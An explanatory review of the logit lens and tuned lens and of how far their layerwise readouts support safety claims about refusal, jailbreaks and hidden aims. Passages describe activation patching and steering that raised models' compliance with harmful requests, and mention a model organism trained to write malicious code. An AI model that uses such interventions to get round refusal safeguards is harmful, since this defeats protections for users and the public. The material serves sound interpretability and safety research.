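# Layerwise logit decoding as evidence for claims about safety mechanisms

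## How intermediate layers are decoded into words, and what safety papers infer

Layerwise logit decoding is a method for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. It converts the vector of numbers at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words, using the same final step that produces the model's next-word prediction. Researchers first used these lists to see how a prediction develops from layer to layer. AI safety researchers now also use them as evidence that a model recognises a harmful request, forms a refusal, knows that it is being tested, or hides an aim. These are larger claims, and some need much more evidence than others.

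### From text to a prediction

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Unusual words are split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in one Llama model. A language model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its vectors are 1,600 numbers long.

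Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that at layer $\ell$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector just after the attention update. The vector that persists through all this adding is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), unroll the equation: a hidden state equals the original token vector plus every update so far.

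The model applies three operations after the last layer. *Normalisation* rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ maps the result to one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. *Softmax* then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one, using $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model performs these steps at every token position, but only the last position determines the next token of a reply. To write another token, the model appends the one it just produced to its input and runs again.

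### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), tried applying the output step early. For a hidden state from any layer $\ell$, the *logit lens* computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Decoding the last layer reproduces the model's real output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses this as a check on every prompt. Decoding an earlier layer gives the distribution the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

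nostalgebraist ran the lens on GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, and the distribution often came close to its final form long before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an" the intermediate layers offered "enormous" and "massive". After "aut" they offered "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" they offered "million", though the final output was a comma and the abstract has "billion".

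One example fits less well with the picture of steady refinement. When a passage repeated a phrase containing the word "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second occurrence, but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. Dozens of earlier layers had other words as their top guesses, though they evidently carried enough information to copy "plasma". An addendum to the post reports a trace of this information at the position of the first "plasma", where the word kept an unusually high rank in later layers without being the top guess. nostalgebraist therefore described the lens as showing only some of what goes on in the model.

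Intermediate hidden states may also be arranged differently from the states the output step normally decodes. Two later lenses try to correct for this by transforming each layer's hidden state before decoding it. The *tuned lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*) applies a learned map, and the *Jacobian lens* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) applies an averaged derivative.

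### Reading the grid

Papers usually display the results as a grid. In nostalgebraist's plots, the input tokens run along the bottom, the layers run up the side, and each cell shows the top token for that layer and position, so a column follows one position through the model. The decoding scores candidates for the next token, but the words it ranks highly need not be plausible continuations. In a grid from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word at that point in the sentence, and the list looks more like a set of associations than a prediction.

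The top token is only one of tens of thousands in the distribution, so most studies also track another measure. *Rank* is a token's position when the vocabulary is sorted by probability. It can show a word rising long before the word reaches first place, but it doesn't show margins, since a token can rank first with 3% of the probability or with 94%. *Probability* shows margins but hardly separates low-ranked tokens, because the values at rank 100 and rank 10,000 are both close to zero. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the forbidden word stays near zero through layer 21 of 28. After that, it keeps climbing in runs where the model goes on to say the word, while in runs where the model avoids the word, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls. *Entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. It is low whenever a few tokens dominate,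 whether or not they are the right ones.

Many papers also report a *layer of commitment*, the depth at which the model has supposedly settled on its output, but they do not all measure the same thing. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, has the cleanest definition, the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays equal to the final one. Researchers can compute this only once they know the final prediction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies emotion words in a Qwen model, uses the layer where the target word first enters the top 50. A word can meet that standard and then drop out again, although in this case the median rank changed abruptly, from around 10,000 through layer 22 to first or second at layer 23.

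*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives a third definition, based on multiple-choice questions with four options. The four option labels are ranked at each layer, and the decision layer is the one where the rank of the model's final choice, averaged over questions, improves most. This definition yields a layer even when the rank improves gradually. In a small Qwen model, it was layer 25 on all four question sets. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of the answer read off by the lens rose there from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 18 of 32 on three of the sets, but "decision" overstates the change there. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the eventual choice still had an average rank of only 1.97 out of four just afterwards, and accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.59 over the remaining layers.

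### Probes and interventions

Safety papers rarely rely on a lens alone. Another tool is the *probe*, a classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a chosen label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The teaching chapter *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) contrasts probes with the logit lens, which needs no labels because it uses the model's own output step. Neither probes nor lenses change the model's computation.

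Interventions change the hidden state. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction from it, and the researcher observes how the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces part of a hidden state with its value from another input. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, copy one hidden state into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". *Steering* adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state, giving $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts that the model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses.

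A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a particular behaviour, so that they can check an investigative method against a known answer. For example, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code and found "secretly" and "trick" in its Jacobian-lens readouts.

These methods can point to different depths in the same model. In the emotion study, steering worked best at layer 19 and a probe came within 5% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, but the target word did not enter the logit lens's top 50 until layer 23. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* interprets this as a representation that settles first and is later converted into word scores. If that is right, the layer where a word appears in a lens is a poor guide to where the model computed it.

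### A claim about refusal, in four grades

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a typical safety claim. It argues that chat models detect a harmful request in the early layers, and that the middle layers then attach a negative "emotion" to it, which the logit lens displays as words with a negative tone. The late layers refine this into the opening words of a refusal. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safety training, leaves the early detection intact but disrupts the middle step.

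That account combines claims of different strength. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For lens studies, it helps to divide association into recovering information from a model and predicting its behaviour. It also helps to distinguish the claim that one intervention has an effect from the claim that a full mechanism has been identified.

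| Claim | In the refusal case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Early hidden states carry recoverable information about whether a request is harmful | Classifiers fall to chance once harmful and harmless requests share topic, wording and authorship |
| Prediction | Negative words in the middle-layer readout forecast a refusal | The model answers requests with such readouts as often as requests without them |
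| Causal | Changing the middle-layer judgement changes whether the model refuses | Refusal rates stay put, or move as much after an arbitrary change of the same size |
| Mechanism | Recognition of harm produces the middle-layer judgement, which produces the refusal, and jailbreaks break the first link | Altering the early state leaves the middle state unchanged, or restoring the middle state during a jailbreak does not bring the refusal back |

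Zhou and colleagues used two simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from normal prompts, based on the hidden state at the last token position. The classifiers passed 95% accuracy within the first several layers, in models with and without safety training. The hidden states clearly differ between the two sets of prompts, but the difference may reflect style rather than harm. The harmful requests came from three published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could do just as well by detecting style. The classifiers scored near chance on the raw token vectors, before any layer had run, but this does not rule out style, because in a chat format the last token is the same whatever the user has asked.

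Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently the same few tokens topped the lists decoded from middle layers across harmful prompts. Across seven chat models, those with higher consistency tended to have fewer successful jailbreaks (a correlation of −0.810) and, less clearly, to comply less with plain harmful requests (−0.516). Because this result compares models with one another, it does not establish that the tokens decoded for a given prompt predict the model's response to it.

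A model's internal information about harm does not by itself determine its response. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip layers to save computation, reports that a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the same model and prompt, changing one later decision about which layers to run was enough to reverse the safety outcome, even though the probe had strongly marked the prompt as harmful both times.

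Zhou and colleagues also replaced the layer-23 hidden state at the last position of a harmful request with the corresponding state from an innocuous request, such as one about editing photos on a phone. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 23.6% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 11.4% to 78.8% in Vicuna-7B, but only from zero to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B-chat. This is causal evidence about the hidden state at that layer and position, but weaker evidence about the emotion words, because the replacement also changes everything else in the state, including information about the request's topic.

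The mechanism claim has the least support. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. So a model can refuse without the judgement of harm that is supposed to come first. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge most in layers 20 to 28, and conjectures that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' account, but similarity between directions is an observation, the weakest kind of evidence for a mechanism.

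Even a clean intervention would not rule out other mechanisms for refusal. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example and conclude that inducing it by changing hidden states does not identify *the* refusal mechanism or show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only structure in the model that does. Testing the claim about jailbreaks also requires the reverse of the transplant that Zhou and colleagues performed. An experimenter would put the middle-layer state from the plain harmful request into the run on the jailbreak version and check whether the refusal returns.

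## What the decoding formula assumes

To apply the logit lens is to treat an intermediate hidden state as if it had just left the last layer. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the skipped layers would have done. In a model with $L$ layers, let $u_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, from attention and MLP together. The final hidden state is then

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k,$$

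and the model's logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$. Belrose and colleagues derive the lens by setting the sum to zero, which leaves $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, describes the same step as an ablation of every later attention block and MLP. A lens readout therefore shows what the hidden state would produce with the later layers switched off. Testing a causal claim requires a different experiment, one that changes the hidden state and lets the later layers respond as usual.

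Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, reach the formula by another route. They treat the output step as a function $v(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$ and expand it as a Taylor series around the intermediate state:

$$v(h_L) = v(h_\ell) + Dv(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term of a Taylor series and drops every term that involves what the later layers added, $h_L - h_\ell$. This truncation is accurate when $h_L - h_\ell$ is small, but nothing in a transformer keeps it small. Chen and colleagues warn that the remainders in their expansions may not vanish, and they treat the expansions as ways to rewrite a model's computation rather than as approximations to it.

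Errors come from taking the top words as a description of what the hidden state contains, or as a forecast of what the model will write, rather than from the calculation itself. *Missed content* is information in the hidden state whose word ranks low. *False content* is a high-ranking word that does not match what the later layers will compute from the state. Content is *true but unused* when a word correctly names information in the hidden state but changing that information would not change the output.

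### What the later layers add

The later updates almost never sum to zero on a given prompt. A weaker assumption is that they sum to zero on average, so that the lens has no consistent bias towards particular words. Belrose and colleagues call even this assumption somewhat arbitrary, because a model can learn to rely on the average later update as a constant offset. Suppose the middle layers add the same extra weight to "danger" on every prompt, and the later layers always subtract it. The lens would show "danger" for cake recipes as well as for bomb-making, and a researcher who decoded only harmful prompts would mistake it for recognition of harm. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens was strongly biased towards particular tokens in some models, and the tuned lens includes a learned constant to correct this.

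A constant can't correct for updates that differ from prompt to prompt, and some of those updates contain the answer. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models and examined how the answer comes to lie along the output directions. Most of the state after the last layers was new content, and the best-fitting rotation of the earlier state captured only 38% of the change over those layers. On average, the final prediction became the top decoded token, and stayed there, at layer 9.2, but at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. If larger models work the same way, the answer is often missing from an early readout because no layer has added it yet.

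Later layers can also remove a word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the forbidden word falls after about layer 25 when the model obeys. Without the instruction to avoid the word, its probability rises almost identically whether or not the model ends up writing it. The instruction therefore seems to take effect in the last few layers, and a high readout at layer 24 is a poor predictor of whether the model will obey.

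### Directions that change on the way

Even if the later layers add a great deal, the lens could still describe what the hidden state contains so far, but only if each concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the architecture does not require this. Only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, and earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix information in whatever way suits the next computation.

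The original post, *interpreting GPT*, imagines a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its input. The lens would fail on it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) supplies the algebra. Write the hidden state as a row vector and rotate it with a matrix $Q$, so that $h$ becomes $hQ$. Then replace every weight matrix $W$ that reads the state with $Q^\top W$. Each product stays the same,

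$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The only obstacle is the normalisation that comes before these matrices. If a later layer rotates the state back before the output step, the model's outputs do not change, but the lens gives different words for every layer in between.

The smallest example has two words and two coordinates, without normalisation. Coordinate 1 is the score for "refuse" and coordinate 2 the score for "comply". At an early layer the hidden state is $h = (0, 2)$, so the lens gives

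$$p(\text{comply}) = \frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^2} \approx 0.88.$$

The later layers swap the two coordinates. As a residual update, they add $(h_2 - h_1,\; h_1 - h_2) = (2, -2)$, so the final state is $(2, 0)$ and the model outputs "refuse" with probability 0.88. The early state had already determined the refusal, so the readout contains false content, "comply", and misses the refusal. It also wrongly suggests that the model leans towards complying until a late safety mechanism overrides it.

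Real models have some protection against this. *interpreting GPT* notes that every layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave information in place. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. But these are only tendencies. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their random starting point, aligned them by their output directions, and found their middle-layer concepts about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Some of the words a lens gives for a middle layer could therefore be accidents of one training run.

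A mismatch may even be useful to the model. Attention averages information across token positions, and if that information lay along the output directions, averaging would mix the predictions at different positions. Oskin found that rotating this information 10 degrees towards those directions damaged next-word prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging, the two rotations did almost equal damage. In these models, attention's updates lay between 75 and 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer. The updates can still affect what the lens shows, because with 50,257 tokens and only 768 coordinates, almost any vector raises the score of some word. An update that carries no information about the answer can therefore put an irrelevant word at the top.

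Information can also be easy to recover by other methods when the output directions show little of it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studies models that miscount items in a text. Probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly ($R^2 > 0.99$) from the hidden states at the items, even though the model's output was wrong. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a map for each layer, as the tuned lens does. In two models with 32 billion parameters, it ranked the eventual token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens almost never did so until the final phase. The early success may reflect only what the current word suggests about the next one, but the logit-lens readout lacked even that information.

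### Normalisation

Normalisation mostly affects how confident a readout looks. The lens divides by the size of $h_\ell$, while the model's real output divides by the size of $h_L$. Dividing all the scores by a positive number keeps their order but changes the probabilities. Suppose "comply" leads "refuse" by 2 at layer $\ell$, and the later layers double the size of the state without favouring either word. Normalisation alone then reduces the lead to 1 and the probability of "comply" from 0.88 to 0.73. In Oskin's models, the state grew 1.74-fold over the layers where the answer appeared.

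Multiplying a layer's hidden states by a positive factor does not by itself change the readout, because normalisation cancels the factor. Mazaheri (2026) notes in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that for any such factor, there is a network that computes the same function with its hidden states at one layer scaled by that factor. The rotations described above, however, do change the readout.

The final normalisation also makes each logit depend on every coordinate. For this reason, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) warns against interpreting a direction in the residual stream directly as a change to the logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the resulting error for a method closely related to the logit lens, which estimates each attention head's contribution to the final logits while holding the normalisation scale fixed. In the original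 GPT-2, these estimates differed from the heads' true direct effects by 49% on average. In a version retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero. These figures are for single heads, and the error for a whole hidden state could be smaller or larger.

Some older architectures normalise after each addition instead of before each block. Their final state is not a plain sum of updates, so the derivation above does not apply. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* handles this case by setting the later blocks to zero while keeping their normalisation steps.

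### Concepts without a token of their own

A lens can rank only the tokens in the vocabulary, and many concepts that matter for safety are not single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes. The phrase appears in Jacobian-lens readouts as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that the two belong together. A single token can also be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that a highly ranked "photo" may stand for photographs or be the first piece of "photoperiodism".

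A common workaround is to track the first token of a longer word, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does. This works well when few other words begin with the same token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses lens scores to find promising first tokens, has the model complete them with the original prompt as context, and then scores the completed phrases against the hidden state. Because the model sees the prompt during completion, it may produce a phrase that the hidden state does not contain, so the method depends heavily on the final scoring.

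A list of separate words also leaves out the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which does not show how the three are connected. This matters more for a readout with "user", "harm" and "prevent", which would fit both a model that is protecting a user from harm and one that is stopping a user from preventing harm.

### Right word, no causal role

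A second toy model has a third coordinate, which neither word's score includes. Coordinates 1 and 2 are again the scores for "refuse" and "comply", and the early state is $h = (3, 0, 1)$. The later layers replace coordinate 1 with three times coordinate 3 by adding $(3h_3 - h_1,\; 0,\; 0)$. For this state the update is $3 \times 1 - 3 = 0$, so the lens and the output agree, and both give "refuse" a probability of 0.95. They disagree if only coordinate 1 or only coordinate 3 is erased at the early layer.

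| Early hidden state | "Refuse" in the lens | "Refuse" in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, (3, 0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coordinate 1 erased, (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Coordinate 3 erased, (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The word in the readout is correct, and coordinate 1 carries information about the refusal. But coordinate 1 holds a leftover copy that the later layers overwrite, and the refusal depends entirely on a coordinate that does not affect the readout. The derivation requires the later updates to sum to zero for the unmodified state. A causal reading also requires them to sum to zero after someone changes the state.

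Agreement with the final output therefore cannot show that the model uses the decoded content. A second model whose later layers do nothing, so that coordinate 1 does determine the refusal, would have the same readouts and outputs as the toy model whenever coordinate 1 equals three times coordinate 3. Testing more prompts does not help if the coordinates always vary together, as they would if both came from the same earlier estimate of harm. A lens with better agreement does not help either, because a map trained to match the output could use either coordinate equally well. Only an intervention that changes one coordinate independently of the other can distinguish the two models.

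One ablation may not be enough, however. Suppose the later layers instead set coordinate 1 to the larger of its old value and three times coordinate 3. Erasing either coordinate alone leaves "refuse" at 0.95, and erasing both lowers it to 0.50. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that when an ablation has no effect on a real model, this does not prove that the ablated part was unused, because a redundant copy may have taken its place.

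Unused content has been observed in practice. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered only to a probe shifted the probe's reading but had much less effect on the model's answers than removing features that the model also used. Mazaheri found three components whose effects on a Jacobian-lens readout were within 12% of one another but whose effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) accordingly treats logit-lens scores as evidence about representation only and pairs them with interventions.

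The assumptions therefore permit different errors:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Later updates average zero | Later layers supply the answer, or cancel a word that is always there | Missed or false content |
| Concepts keep their output directions | A later layer rotates or swaps directions | Missed and false content together |
| Normalisation acts as it does at the end | The state's size changes with depth | Probabilities too high or too low |
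| A concept fits one token | The concept has no token, or shares one | Missed or false content |
| Later updates would stay the same if the state changed | Later layers overwrite what the lens decoded | True but unused content |

### How a word list can create a decision

Full readouts are long and messy, so many studies track only a few chosen words. If a researcher applies softmax to just "refuse" and "comply", with logits $z_r$ and $z_c$, the result is

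$$p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{e^{z_r} + e^{z_c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_r - z_c)}}.$$

The two-word softmax depends only on the difference between the two words' scores. Its two probabilities always sum to one, even if neither word is near the top of the full vocabulary. Suppose that in GPT-2's vocabulary "refuse" scores 3, 500 unrelated tokens score 5, and all other tokens, including "comply", score 0. "Refuse" then ranks 501st, with a probability of about 0.02% over the full vocabulary, but the two-word softmax gives it 95%.

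The formula can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the difference in scores rises by 1 per layer, from −4 to 4, the probability of "refuse" rises from 0.02 to 0.98, with most of the increase, from 0.12 to 0.88, in the middle four layers. A plot of the probability would look like a decision made in those layers, though the difference in scores rose at a constant rate. The probability also depends on how many words are in each list. With eight refusal words and one compliance word, all with equal scores, the probability of refusal is 8/9, or 0.89.

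Restricting the list can still be the right choice. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which looks for hidden arithmetic in DeepSeek V3, reports that a Jacobian lens raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. Ranking the integers only against one another removes that shared rise. The study also has a known correct value to compare with the top integer, whereas a study of refusal usually has no independent record of whether the outcome was already determined at layer 15.

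The choice of words needs checking. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) sums "yes" and "no" over capitalised and lower-case forms, with and without a leading space, and adds the Chinese equivalents for Qwen. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which compares multiple-choice and open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge, uses "I" as its sign of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, because that model's refusals usually begin "I cannot" or "I can't". In the sampled open-ended answers, "I" opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers. That justifies using "I" at the output, but it could rank highly at a middle layer for other reasons.

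*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses longer lists, with eight refusal tokens such as "Sorry" and "unable" and eight compliance tokens such as "Sure" and "To". It repeats its measurement with 16 pairs of random lists of the same size, half of them also matched for the length of each token's unembedding vector. This controls for effects that any two lists would show, but not for words missing from the lists. The compliance list omits "The", which opened 31% of Llama's compliant answers in the hazardous-knowledge study.

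Ranking a word against the whole vocabulary avoids an artificial comparison between just two words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) did this for 17 refusals that a model had written. In all 17, "Sorry" first ranked top at layer 22 or 23. The study presents this as the depth at which particular words begin to rank first, and adds that it "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

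## Measured errors of the logit lens, and what the tuned lens corrects

How much the logit lens's assumptions matter depends on how badly they fail in real models. Belrose and colleagues measured these failures in several families of openly available models and designed the tuned lens to correct them. Later studies added newer models and looked more closely at the early layers, where the two lenses' outputs differ most.

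### Errors in open models

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but much worse on some other models. Belrose and colleagues ran it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, using the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer as input, and the readouts made no sense before layer 21. They used a more forgiving version of the lens that nostalgebraist had devised for GPT-Neo. It keeps the last transformer layer and skips only the layers between that one and the layer being read.

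For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word. A safety researcher could easily mistake this repetition for a sign that the model is focusing on danger. If a request contains the word "bomb", the lens may rank "bomb" first at that position for many layers, but it might rank "cake" first just as persistently for a recipe.

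To measure the lens's bias towards particular tokens, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text, which gives an overall share $\bar q_\ell(v)$ for each token $v$. They did the same for the model's real output, which gives $\bar p(v)$. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v) \log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)},$$

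and it is zero only if every token gets the right share overall. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, a typical token in the model's output gets about a sixteenth of its proper share from the lens. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, though one model is 75 times the size of the other.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a series of biased readouts can't represent a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. An observer can't predict which way a rational belief will move, but anyone who knew the lens's bias could make money by betting against its early readouts. This is a problem for any account in which a model first leans towards complying and then refuses, because part of that change may be the lens's bias shrinking in layers closer to the output.

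A lens can have no bias and still be inaccurate, for example if it gives the model's average output distribution for every prompt. Its output therefore also has to be compared with the model's prompt by prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) did this for four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on true-or-false questions about a passage. The median divergence between the logit-lens distribution and the final one fell below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers.

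Belrose and colleagues point to two likely causes of the errors besides later updates whose average is not zero. One is that a few coordinates of the hidden state often vary far more than all the others. In Pythia 12B, two of these outliers appear at layer 4 and account for most of the variation from that layer on. Since normalisation divides by the size of the whole state, a very large coordinate shrinks the contribution of all the others to the readout.

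The other cause is a change across layers in the covariance of the hidden states, which measures how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Even without the outliers, the covariance matrices of two layers are less similar the further apart the layers are. The last layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers just before it, but the logit lens decodes every layer as if it had the last layer's covariance.

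### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens makes two changes. It adds a learned constant $b_\ell$ to the hidden state, in place of the average later update that the logit lens takes to be zero. It also multiplies the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate, stretch and mix directions to match the arrangement at the last layer. The readout is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

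If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, this is the logit lens, and training starts from there. It then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big],$$

the average divergence between the model's final distribution $p_L$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ for the same prompt. The model itself stays fixed. Training uses about 66 million tokens of text, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

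A more flexible lens could learn a new unembedding for every layer, but for the largest GPT-2 this would require about 80 million parameters per layer, compared with 2.6 million for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

The matrix can correct the error in the first toy model of the previous section, where the logit lens decoded the early state $(0, 2)$ as "comply" because it skips the later layers, which swap the two coordinates. A matrix that swaps the coordinates turns $(0, 2)$ into $(2, 0)$, and the lens then gives "refuse" a probability of 0.88, as the model does.

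In real models, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and it had lower *perplexity* in every model family tested. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the true next token, so lower is better. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better whether or not both lenses kept the last transformer layer.

A tuned lens may not need retraining for chat models, which are what safety researchers mostly study. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, its predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found no significant difference. But these are averages for one pair of models, and a transferred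 lens could do as well on average and still fail on the few prompts that a study of deception or test awareness depends on.

### Two causal tests

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model by changing the hidden state and comparing the effects on the lens and the model.

The first test, *causal basis extraction*, starts by finding the directions that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$, Belrose and colleagues set the hidden state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. (They avoided zero because the model may never encounter that value, and the disruption could then have nothing to do with lost information.) The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

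$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h \text{ with } v \text{ erased})\big)\big].$$

Using the tuned lens as $f$, Belrose and colleagues searched for the most influential direction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's hidden states, ran the later layers on the result, and measured the change in the model's output.

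At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, ranking the directions by their influence on the lens gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their influence on the model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly, the pattern expected if the lens relied on leftover copies. But even the directions that barely influenced the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also uses information that has little effect on the lens.

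A direction could still matter to both while pushing them towards different words. The second test, *stimulus-response alignment*, checks for this. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen input. Let $s_i$ be the resulting change in the log-probability of token $i$ in the lens, and $r_i$ the change in the model's output, each relative to the weighted average change over all tokens. The alignment is the cosine similarity

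$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}},$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the model's original probability for the token, so that rare tokens count for little. Alignment rose with depth, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at all layers.

Together, the tests give causal evidence that, on ordinary text, the directions the lens relies on most also affect the model, and in a broadly similar way. Because both tests average over many tokens, they do not show that a particular word the lens decodes on a particular prompt comes from information the model uses. Suppose a direction shifts the lens by one bit, but only on refusals, and refusals make up one token in 10,000. Its average influence on the lens is then 0.0001 bits, so the lens could be completely wrong about this direction without much effect on the correlation. The two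 Pythia models also had no safety training, so they are of little use for testing how a lens handles refusal.

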